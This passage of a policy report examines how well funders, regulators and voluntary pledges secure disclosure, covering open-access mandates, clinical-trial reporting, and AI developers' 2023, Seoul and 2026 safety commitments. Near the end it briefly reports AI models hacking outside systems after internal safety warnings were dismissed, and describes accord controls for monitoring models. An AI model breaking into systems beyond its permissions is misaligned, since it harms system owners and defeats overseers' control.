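| NIH, May–December 2005 | Request | Papers deposited under the policy | 3.8% |
| NIH, May 2005–December 2007 | Request | Papers already public | 7.6% |
| NIH, May 2005–December 2007 | Request | Papers from all sources | 19% |
| NIH, April–August 2008 | Requirement | Estimated papers per month | 56% |
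| NIH, March 2012 | Requirement | Overall rate | 75% |
| NIH, April 2014 | Requirement and delayed payments | Overall rate | 82% |
| Wellcome, March 2012 | Requirement | Overall rate | 55% |
| Wellcome, April 2014 | Requirement and withheld payments | Overall rate | 69% |

The share of papers that broke the rule fell by about 30% at both funders, from 45% to 31% at Wellcome and from 25% to 18% at NIH. Wellcome's gain was larger in percentage points (14, compared with 7 at NIH) because more of its papers had been breaking the rule to begin with. At both funders, most of the noncompliance persisted for at least the first year or so.

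Some scientists had not heard about the penalties. Techdirt's *Do Nature's Publishers Even Read Their Own Articles About Open Access?* (2014) quotes a *Nature* interview with Sheila MacNeil, a tissue engineer whose Wellcome-funded paper was not free to read. "This is new to me," MacNeil said, and promised to make the paper available. Universities later helped publicize the penalties. In *Wellcome Open Access policy and non-compliance* (2015), LSHTM, a London medical school, warned its researchers that sanctions could cost them up to 10% of a grant.

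Sometimes the publisher was at fault. Information Today Europe's *Wellcome Trust warns publishers over OA failings* reports that Wellcome and five other medical funders had paid over £765,000 in fees for almost 400 articles from 2014–15 that never appeared in the archive. Withholding a scientist's grant is a clumsy way to correct a publisher, although it gives the scientist a reason to chase the missing article.

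### How much of the rise came from the money?

Neither funder randomly chose which grants to threaten, and compliance at NIH had already risen 5 percentage points between the end of 2009 and March 2012. At that pace it would have reached almost 80% by April 2014 without any delayed payments, so the new policy would account for only two or three points. But Poynder thought that growth was levelling off, and if so, the delays had a larger effect.

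NIH also made compliance easier during the same months. It improved its publication-tracking software in 2012, and in January 2013 it gave universities a tool for finding missing papers and ran a webinar on the new rules. The surge in May 2013 is too sudden for a gradual trend to explain, but the threat and the help could both have contributed. They probably reinforced each other, since a list of missing papers is more useful to a university when those papers could delay its funding.

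Comparisons with other papers are better evidence that the requirement raised compliance than that the funding delays did. In mid-2014, 66% of papers by outside scientists with NIH funding were free to read after three years, compared with 31% of all papers in the same medical database, according to Sustaining the Knowledge Commons' *June 30, 2014 Dramatic Growth of Open Access* (2014). The 31% includes NIH-funded papers, so the gap with papers without NIH funding was wider. But papers that old came out well before the delays began. The rate was slightly higher, at 71%, for NIH's own staff, who don't need outside grants, though NIH has other ways to press its employees to comply.

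In March 2012, before either funder cracked down, both had a requirement, yet NIH was 20 points ahead. Poynder suggested that NIH had more authority and had pursued compliance more actively, and that the longer delay it allowed may have made publishers more cooperative. Cameron Neylon, replying to the article, credited the link between depositing a paper and reporting on a grant. If Neylon was right, tracking papers by number helped even before a missing number could stop a payment.

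Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto (2018) compared 12 funders using about 1.3 million papers, two-thirds of which were free to read. Winter reports in *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* that the rates ranged from about 90% for NIH and Wellcome to 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. These figures include papers on journal websites as well as in archives, so the 90% does not show that either funder's compliance rate kept rising after 2014.

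Larivière and Sugimoto argue that the funder matters more than the culture of the field. They attribute the differences in compliance to enforcement, deposit at the time of publication and, most of all, infrastructure such as archives. Field still made some difference. *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (Wareham, 2018) notes that compliance was almost complete in biomedicine but lower in chemistry, engineering and the social sciences. Comparing NIH with a social science funder therefore exaggerates what NIH's rules achieved.

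Canada's main health research funder is a fairer comparison. About half of the papers it funded were free to read within a year of publication, although some authors still had time left to comply. Winter points out that this funder also asked scientists for links to their papers, but that it was unclear what would happen if they ignored the request. The funder had also supported a Canadian version of PubMed Central, which closed in 2018 after receiving only 4% of the funded studies. Scientists could comply in other ways, so the 4% is not a compliance rate, but it does show that building an archive doesn't ensure that scientists will use it.

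### Does this work for data?

A finished paper is a single document, and software can easily check whether it is in an archive. Sharing data takes more work, because one project can produce dozens of data sets and each may need weeks of cleaning and explanation. It is also harder to verify, because software can confirm that an identifier leads to a file but can't reliably determine whether the file contains everything an outsider needs to check the paper. If a funder released money for any valid identifier, some scientists would upload the minimum.

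NIH has relied on data-sharing plans instead. From 2003 it expected applicants seeking more than $500,000 in any one year to address data sharing. According to Harvard Medical School, a study led by Eric Campbell found that requiring such plans had made a difference. Before the policy, in a report from 2000, 44% of geneticists admitted withholding data that other researchers had requested.

In January 2023, NIH extended the duty to nearly all NIH-funded research that produces scientific data. Applicants must submit a data management and sharing plan, which becomes a condition of the grant once NIH approves it. The data are due when the paper is published or the grant ends, whichever comes first. If a scientist doesn't follow the plan, NIH can add conditions to the grant, end it, or take the breach into account in later funding decisions.

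NIH can withhold money over data too, but breaches are much harder to find. Scientists write their own plans and can give legal, ethical or technical reasons for keeping some data private. To spot a breach, somebody has to read the plan, work out which data were due and open the files. Handling papers is cheap by comparison. In its 2006 report, NIH estimated that full compliance with the public access policy would cost $3.5 million a year for 65,000 papers, or about $54 each, which would not pay for much of a data specialist's time.

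Any compliance rate published for the 2023 policy before 2028 will mostly reflect projects that produced papers quickly. Many NIH grants run for up to five years, so some data from the first projects will not be due until then.

British experience suggests that a data-sharing rule has a limited effect without enforcement. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for seven public research funders, tells researchers to include a data availability statement in their papers and generally expects more than an offer to share on request. It has mostly relied on them to comply voluntarily. A study of 3,277 records of articles from four British universities, published in 2021 and early 2022, compared papers with and without UKRI funding. Papers from five of the seven funders were more likely to include a statement than papers without UKRI funding, even after adjusting for publisher and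 university. Papers from the arts and humanities funder were less likely to include one.

Practical help seems to have mattered. Among papers with a statement, those funded by the Natural Environment Research Council had more than four times the odds of including a direct link to data or a description of them as those without UKRI funding. The council tells scientists which archives to use and helps them deposit their data. In a small survey that accompanied the study, UKRI-funded scientists most often cited a lack of time or support as the reason for not sharing. The researchers looked for links but did not test whether the data were complete, so their results are only weak evidence that the shared data were usable.

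A funder that wanted usable data could combine NIH's automatic check with a human one. Software would confirm that each promised data set had an identifier, and a specialist would open a random sample of the data sets before the funder released the final payment. The funder would also have to pay for the time scientists spend preparing data, or the penalty would fall hardest on laboratories with the fewest staff.

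The same approach could work for AI evaluation results. Developers already name many of their tests in system cards, so each test could have an identifier linked to its settings and transcripts, and a reviewer could open a sample. A funder, buyer or investor could then check these records before paying. This is harder with incident data, because a developer gains much less from listing an incident than a scientist does from listing a paper.

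## Does a legal duty make companies publish? The record of clinical trials

Journals and funders have little influence over a drug company that pays for its own research, because it has no grant to lose and can sell a medicine without a journal's approval. The United States and the European Union use the law instead, requiring the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a public registry. A sponsor is the company, university or other body that runs a trial and is legally responsible for it.

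Drug companies have secrets to protect, as AI developers do, and can lose sales or face lawsuits over a bad trial result. The legal duty to publish has only partly worked on them. When researchers first counted, sponsors had posted results for about half of the trials due in Europe and just under two-thirds of those due in the US. Companies did better than universities, even though the US regulator had fined nobody. British universities made the biggest recorded improvement, after a parliamentary committee wrote to them.

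### The American rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies can sell in the US. Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, sponsors must register certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, and post the results there. The duty covers trials that test a product the FDA regulates and have a connection to the US. It excludes phase 1 trials (small early tests of a drug) and feasibility studies of devices. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), the duty applies whether the results are good or bad, and whether the product reaches the market or not.

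Results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is when the last participant has the final check-up for the trial's main outcome. A sponsor can get a certificate of delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

For ten years people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of this with criteria that a program can check against the registry. The first results under the rule came due in January 2018. The maximum fine was $10,000 a day, which inflation adjustments had raised to $12,103 by 2019. At that rate, a year of fines for a single trial would total about $4.4 million.

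Registration matters as much as the deadline. If a sponsor registers a trial before it starts, outsiders know that it exists and can see later if the results are missing. But *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that only 64% of 1,091 trials from seven universities had been on a registry from the start. Even a partial list is still far more than outsiders have for AI evaluations. A developer can run a test, dislike the result and leave it out of the system card without outsiders knowing that the test took place.

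### How many sponsors complied

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due under the new rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported results on time, 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all, and 1,523 had not reported. Many of the breaches were short, and the median trial took 424 days to report, 59 days too long. But the share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

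Companies reported 50% of their trials on time, according to Fierce Biotech's *More than half of clinical trials still hidden from public view*. The rate was 34% for universities and other non-industry sponsors and 31% for the US government. After adjusting for the number of trials each sponsor ran and other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time as non-industry sponsors outside government. Companies had a smaller advantage in reporting at all, with odds 1.6 times as high.

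Once a trial was overdue, a company was less likely than other sponsors to report it. One explanation is that companies with a working reporting system post their results by the deadline, so a higher proportion of the late company trials involve abandoned products, failed firms or deliberate secrecy. A university's late trials may include more that staff just haven't got round to reporting. This is a guess, because the study has no data on motives.

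FDA (2026) has since done its own count and found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under the law, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 study. The drop may not mean that compliance improved, because many of the trials FDA counted had been overdue for longer than those in the 2019 study and so had more time to report. FDA also did not say how many results arrived on time.

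The European Commission set a simpler rule. It told sponsors to post results within 12 months of completion for nearly all drug trials on the EU register since 2004, and gave them until December 2016 to deal with the backlog. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found results for 3,601 of the 7,274 trials that were due (49.5%). Companies had reported results for 68.1% of their due trials, and non-commercial sponsors for only 11.0%.

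Some trials with no results in the registry have published them elsewhere. When Goldacre's team searched for results from a random sample of 100 unreported trials, it found 46 in journals and five in other places. If that sample was typical, about three-quarters of the trials that were due to report had published results somewhere. The registry is still worth having, because every sponsor is asked for the same outcomes and side effects, which journal articles often report less completely. It also saves readers from having to search for the results themselves.

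The European register had a worse problem because sponsors could hide an overdue trial by leaving out its completion date. Of 11,531 trials that every participating country had marked as finished, 3,392 had no completion date, so nobody could tell whether their results were due. Only 22% of the otherwise eligible trials without a date had results. Most of the omissions may have been careless, but they still made sponsors' reporting records look better. The US rule deals with this by making sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries. If a trial looks overdue because the sponsor entered the wrong date, the sponsor is in breach.

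### What happened when Parliament asked

Alongside the 2018 study, Goldacre's team launched a public tracker that ranked sponsors and listed each missing trial by name. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had already examined the problem in its report *Research integrity*. In January 2019 its chair, Norman Lamb, wrote to 41 universities and quoted each one's figures from the tracker, according to Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Chair Uses EU TrialsTracker Data in Letters* (2019). Lamb gave the universities until the summer to upload their missing results and announced a hearing at which the committee would ask persistent offenders to explain themselves. The committee returned to the subject that autumn, according to Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Follows-Up on Trials Transparency* (2019).

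*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 major universities. On average, the universities had posted results for 29% of their due trials in October 2018 and 91% in June 2021.

The 29% figure makes the starting point look worse than it was, because it gives a university with one due trial the same weight as one with 61. Across all the universities, 119 of 232 due trials (51%) had results online in 2018, and 737 of 796 (93%) did in 2021. The number of trials counted as due more than tripled, probably in part because universities filled in missing dates, which revealed overdue trials that the tracker could not detect before. The sixfold rise in trials with results online is a better indication of how much work the universities did than either percentage.

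The tracker alone probably didn't cause this. Keestra and colleagues cite an assessment of 26 major European research institutions that found an average reporting rate of 28%. Those institutions had the same duty, and the tracker covered them too, but the British committee had not written to them. In the US, a similar tracker was online by January 2019, but on-time reporting stayed flat through September, when the study there ended.

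Keestra's team also points out that British universities had posted results for only about a tenth of their trials on the US registry, which the letters didn't mention. This comparison is weaker, because *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that US law covered only four of the trials due. Universities that didn't post results there were ignoring good practice, but they were almost never breaking the law. Parliament also doesn't deserve all the credit, because campaigners and academics were pressing British universities over the same period.

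It is also unclear whether the improvement will last. Keestra's team scored each university's written policy on trial reporting out of seven, and the average rose only from 2.8 to 4.6. Six of the 20 policies still did not require researchers to post the results of drug trials on the European register. Some universities may have cleared the backlog that Parliament asked about without fixing the process that caused it. Others improved their process but left their written policy unchanged. Imperial College London, for example, began running workshops and reminding researchers when results were due.

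Lamb's letters were based on a list of named trials with dates, so the universities could not answer with a general statement about their commitment to openness. A legislative committee could write to every major AI developer in an afternoon, but to question them as specifically, it would need a list of the evaluations each developer had run and the incidents it had found.

### Many reminders and no fines

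Before FDA can fine a sponsor, it sends a pre-notice, a letter like the one it sent the drug company Duchesnay, which points out a possible breach and asks the sponsor to correct it. If the sponsor does nothing, FDA can issue a notice of noncompliance, its formal finding that the sponsor broke the rules. The sponsor then has 30 days to correct the breach before it risks a fine, according to FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement. A company that misses the reporting deadline therefore does not immediately start owing $12,103 a day. It faces little financial risk until FDA issues a notice of noncompliance, which FDA hardly ever does.

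Between 2013 and spring 2026, FDA sent 232 pre-notices and eight notices of noncompliance but issued no fines, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* gives the same number of letters. The eight notices went to five companies, two doctors and a foundation. In October 2026, FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). If those were the only additions, the total is now ten. DeVito's team estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

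FDA told the team in 2018 that its goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action", and that it concentrated on risky or important trials and on repeat offenders. That is a sensible way to choose cases. A notice may well be enough when FDA sends one, since its table lists response letters for six of the eight notices, dated roughly four to ten months later. But eight notices are very few when more than a thousand trials are overdue.

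FDA has become more active. On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, although some of these trials may only have needed to finish the registry's quality check. According to TranspariMED (2026), a group that campaigns for trial reporting, FDA had never before contacted most of the institutions about this duty. FDA has also put its pre-notices on a public dashboard, after a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines. But it refused the petitioners' request for fines, and Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that it cited its discretion over when to impose them.

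Europe now has a stronger law but similar problems enforcing it. Since 2022 the Clinical Trials Regulation has required sponsors to post a scientific summary and a plain-language one, normally within a year, or within six months for trials in children. TranspariMED reports that, of the first 234 trials due, sponsors had fully reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had not fully reported the other 98.

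Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) counted a trial as failing if its summary left out the number of participants or the main outcome, if the sponsor had redacted the data, or if there was no plain-language version. The 2018 study accepted any posted results, however late. The two rates are almost the same, but sponsors under the new law were meeting a much higher standard.

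| Trials | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU, January 2018 (7,274 due) | Any results, however late | 49.5% |
| US, September 2019 (4,209 due) | Results within a year | 40.9% |
| US, September 2019 (4,209 due) | Any results, however late | 63.8% |
| US, 2026 (FDA's analysis) | Any results, however late | 70.4% |
| 20 UK universities, October 2018 (232 due) | Any results, however late | 51% |
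| 20 UK universities, June 2021 (796 due) | Any results, however late | 93% |
| EU, first trials under the new law (234 due) | Two complete summaries, on time | 49.6% |

Regulators in 30 countries are responsible for enforcing the European law. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* describes six national regulators that were chasing missing results from older trials, an effort TranspariMED called "remarkably successful", and four that seemed to be doing little or nothing. In June 2026 Health Action International (2026) and other health groups asked the European Medicines Agency to put the weak compliance on its board's agenda. The agency's reply, *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), promised email reminders, better monitoring of each country and regular public counts of trials with results. It did not mention fines,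 but it said that national governments were considering further measures.

### Why did companies do better than universities?

Companies and universities in the US faced the same tiny risk of a fine, so that risk can't explain much of the difference between them.

Staffing probably explains part of why companies report more. In the US study, the odds of reporting results were 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. In the European study, the busiest quarter of sponsors reported 78% of their trials and the least busy quarter reported 18%. A company that runs hundreds of trials can employ people to post the results. A university has the legal duty to report, but the work usually falls to the lead researcher, who may have changed jobs or retired. A comment that the University of Oxford published with the US study suggests a "transparency officer"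 to help researchers report. Staffing probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because companies still did better after the researchers adjusted for the number of trials.

Companies also need more from the regulator than universities do. McDermott notes that a company applying to sell a product must certify that it has complied with the registry rules. A delay to an important drug could cost far more than the fine, and universities seldom apply to sell drugs. Other evidence on FDA's influence is mixed. According to RAPS's *Study*, a report on research published in July 2026, companies completed the further studies that FDA required or they promised at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, and published most of the results. But Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many studies of this kind were behind schedule or overdue. Both findings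 can be true if companies finish late. They already have their approval by then, so FDA has less leverage over them.

Reputation could matter too, especially with investors. Clinical Leader's *Clinical Trial Disclosure Noncompliance* warns that unreported trials can endanger a merger when the buyer's lawyers find them. British universities evidently care about their reputations as well, since they responded strongly once Parliament embarrassed them. They may have lagged because hardly anyone was checking before 2018.

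Researchers could test these explanations. If staffing matters, a university that hires someone to handle trial results should improve more than similar universities that don't. If companies are worried about their next application to FDA, each should report more reliably on drugs it still hopes to sell than on drugs it has dropped. A tracker could test the effect of reputation by publicly naming a random half of the overdue sponsors and comparing them with the rest a few months later. FDA could have tested its March 2026 messages in a similar way, by sending them to a random half of the list first.

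If staffing is the main obstacle to reporting, large AI developers should find a reporting law easy to obey, because they can easily afford compliance staff. If drug companies comply mainly because FDA controls whether they can sell their drugs, a reporting law for AI would achieve much less unless the regulator also controlled something the developers needed. Raising the maximum fine would not fix that if, as with FDA, nobody ever had to pay it. Sanctions could also be better matched to the type of sponsor. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) lists withheld government grants among the possible penalties for unreported trials, which should worry a university more than a large drug company.

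### Getting the patients' data

Registry results are summaries, such as the average change in blood pressure and the number of people who had a side effect. To redo the analysis, an outsider needs participant-level data, with a separate record for each patient. The registry rules do not require sponsors to publish those records, and outsiders often cannot get them even when a journal article includes a data statement. Several drug companies share the records through gatekeepers instead of publishing them.

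The platforms differ mainly in who decides whether researchers get the data. At the YODA Project, Yale University decides. Johnson & Johnson, the project's best-known partner, gave Yale the authority to approve or refuse requests for the company's trial data. ClinicalStudyDataRequest, which GSK started in 2013 and other companies later joined, sends research proposals to an independent panel, but the company first checks whether it can supply the data. Vivli, a nonprofit platform, lists trials from many companies and universities, which can review requests themselves or use an independent panel.

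An applicant usually has to submit a research plan, declare any conflicts of interest and sign a data-use agreement. The researcher then normally analyses the patients' records in a secure online workspace that doesn't allow downloads. Getting access generally takes months, because lawyers on both sides have to accept the agreement and someone may have to anonymise old files.

The platforms approve most of the requests they review, but the approval rate is a poor measure of how easy it is to get the data. It leaves out people who saw the form and gave up, and it counts as approvals projects that later fell through over the contract. Many approved projects have not led to a publication. Some are still under way, and a researcher who finds that the original analysis was correct may not bother to write it up. Even when nothing is published, a company could have been more careful because it knew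 that someone might check.

Critics complain that this paperwork deters people. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, for instance, skipped any *BMJ* data that needed a formal application. A research plan is also hard to write for someone who suspects a problem but can't identify it without seeing the data. If the company decides on requests, it can refuse its most determined critics.

The main reply is that many patients never consented to open release. Removing their names doesn't always protect them, because a rare disease, an age and the date of a hospital visit can together identify someone. A contract lets the data holder act against misuse, and a plan written in advance makes it harder to search the data for an alarming result and then present it as what the study set out to test.

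Privacy justifies restricting access to trial data, but someone other than the company can decide who gets it. Yale can protect patients at least as well as Johnson & Johnson can, and it has less reason to refuse a critic's request. If AI developers deposited their evaluation transcripts with an outside body, that body could likewise decide who may read them, with a deadline for each decision and stricter terms for transcripts of successful cyberattacks.

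## Do voluntary pledges by AI developers hold?

AI developers have made most of their safety promises voluntarily. They agreed to one set of commitments with the White House in 2023, another at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a third with the White House in September 2026. None of the three has a penalty for breaking it, and the companies largely decide how much evidence to show.

Most AI companies keep promises to publish a document by a certain date. There is much less evidence that they keep promises to share information with governments, rivals or outside researchers. Evidence from older industries offers little reassurance. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme did not cut pollution faster than companies outside it. American factories were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when government inspectors were watching them closely.

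### Scoring the commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

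*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments, using evidence up to the end of 2024. The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the team split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. The commitment to public reporting, for example, became seven indicators, including whether a company reported its model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. Two researchers separately graded every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 grades, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

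The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%. OpenAI met 25 (83%) and Apple met four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives the average as 52%. The difference seems to come mainly from Palantir, which gets no points for protecting model weights in the text but full marks in the detailed table.

Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Without the four indicators on labelling, the average score falls to 47%.

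The indicators closest to safety-relevant artifacts show a steep drop from joining a group to passing on information:

| What the company's public documents showed | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It had joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reported its model's capabilities | 16 |
| It shared non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shared information about risks | 7 |
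| It reported its safety evaluations | 5 |
| It shared non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company got the first point by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The average score for information sharing was 53%, or 38% without that point. Every company also reported what its model could do, which is useful for sales. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

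Companies scored 34% on average for third-party reporting, and half scored zero. This commitment was about bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to advertise a bounty, since nobody can respond to one they haven't heard of. A company with no visible bounty for its AI systems therefore probably didn't have one. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty programme but never said the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point.

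The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments. The first group consisted of Inflection and six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Those six averaged 74.4%, while Inflection scored 36.7%, below the later group's average, so it is hard to credit early signing itself for the first group's higher average. The six also include some of the world's largest technology companies, which have plenty of staff to write safety documents.

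### When silence scores zero

Wang's team counted only what companies had published about themselves, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. But the companies had not promised to publish proof that they were keeping their commitments, except for the one on public reporting. A company that privately briefed officials every week could have scored zero for sharing with the government. The low average for protecting model weights (17% or 23%, depending on Palantir's score) has the same problem, because a company might reasonably keep its security measures secret.

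A well-written web page can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a page that lists its actions under each commitment, which is more than most developers offer. The July 2026 version gives nine techniques for assessing risk, but only as examples of what the company "may employ", so a reader can't tell which ones Anthropic used on a particular model. Most of the rubric measures what companies say they share, which work on research data calls declared sharing.

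A company can score high and still have serious internal problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Wang's evidence ended in 2024, so this report does not contradict OpenAI's score of 83%. OpenAI did miss the indicator on empowering its trust and safety teams, but only two companies met it.

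The study also doesn't show how many of the 30 indicators each company would have met without signing, so the 53% doesn't measure the pledge's effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment and explain what they changed because of it. They also want future commitments to state what evidence would be enough to show compliance, and to suit each company's business. Some of the 2023 signatories promised to guard model weights even though they largely didn't develop models.

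After one year, *MIT Technology Review* reached similar conclusions by a different method. It asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang's team, it found more progress on testing and watermarking than on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. Both assessments relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

### The Seoul frameworks

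Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They came from more countries than the 2023 group and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. They mainly promised to publish a safety framework, which sets out which risks would be intolerable and how the company would keep risks below that level. According to the UK government, the frameworks were due before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

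In the first of two paragraphs on openness in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give more detail to trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The text does not name anyone to decide what is disproportionate or appropriate, so in practice each company decides.

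In the second paragraph, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their risks and check whether they follow their own frameworks. A developer that involves no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so. That disclosure would be useful, but the promise does not entitle any researcher to see an evaluation result or use a model.

According to METR's list of published safety policies, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework by the February 2025 summit, counting a draft from xAI. That is a decent result for a promise with no penalty. Three of the ten (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had published theirs before or around the time they signed, so those can't be credited to the pledge. But six of the other seven frameworks appeared between about 3 and 10 February, just before the summit or as it opened, which suggests that the deadline led some companies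 to publish sooner.

It is much harder to tell whether companies followed their frameworks. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that goes through the text paragraph by paragraph, marks two of the eight paragraphs as too abstract to evaluate. It adds that outsiders can't easily judge the most important parts of a framework, which are where the company sets its danger thresholds and whether its safeguards are good enough. A weak framework published on time therefore counts the same as a strong one.

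### Rewriting the promise

The Seoul text lets a company change its approach as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. This is sensible in a field that moves so fast, but it also lets a company openly drop an inconvenient promise without breaking its pledge.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the best-known change to a voluntary pledge. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to do this regardless of what its competitors did. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

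OpenAI had reserved a similar option in its revised framework of April 2025, which said the company might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer promises to be careful only while its rivals are, one real or suspected lapse can release them all from their promises. Each company then needs reliable information about what the others are doing, which voluntary reporting has not provided. An outside body that could inspect every developer would make conditional promises much more useful.

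The new policy does, however, require Anthropic to share more. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and lets outside parties review it, which led to METR's reviews. Anthropic therefore weakened a promise about what it would build but strengthened one about what it would disclose, and a single compliance score would not show both changes.

Revisions also make compliance harder to measure, because a company that edits its policy every year can always comply with the current version. To catch this, an evaluator would have to keep the old versions and score the company against the promise in force when it trained each model. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it can rewrite the policy without asking anyone. It has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its duties under a California law and other rules.

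### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments, did not sign. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the text asks for four layers of control:

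1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems get fixed.

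The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, involves giving anything to the public or to independent researchers. The auditor reports to the board, so a company could carry out the whole plan without showing an outside researcher any test transcripts. The Accord mainly commits companies to being checked, which is valuable, but it does much less for sharing than its reputation suggests.

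It originally had no dates either. The companies agreed to some on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up to follow up the Accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| Date | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and whether it can stop a release |
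| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get an independent committee of the board together to check compliance | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

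The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls are supposed to monitor. The White House says only that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments. Semafor, the news site that first reported the dates, called the Accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

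In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so the compliance rate could not yet be calculated. When the first deadline arrives, it should be easy to count how many companies have named an auditor. Some may have to change very little. Anthropic, for instance, already works with METR and has promised METR employee-level access. As in 2023, a high compliance rate in January could mostly reflect what companies were doing before they signed.

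### For and against the Accord

Speed is a good argument for the Accord. The companies made dated commitments about nine weeks after signing, while American officials took almost ten years to settle which clinical trials the 2007 reporting law covered. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the 2023 pledges, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and avoid designing everything around legal risk. Outside auditing of AI is new enough that some experimenting would help.

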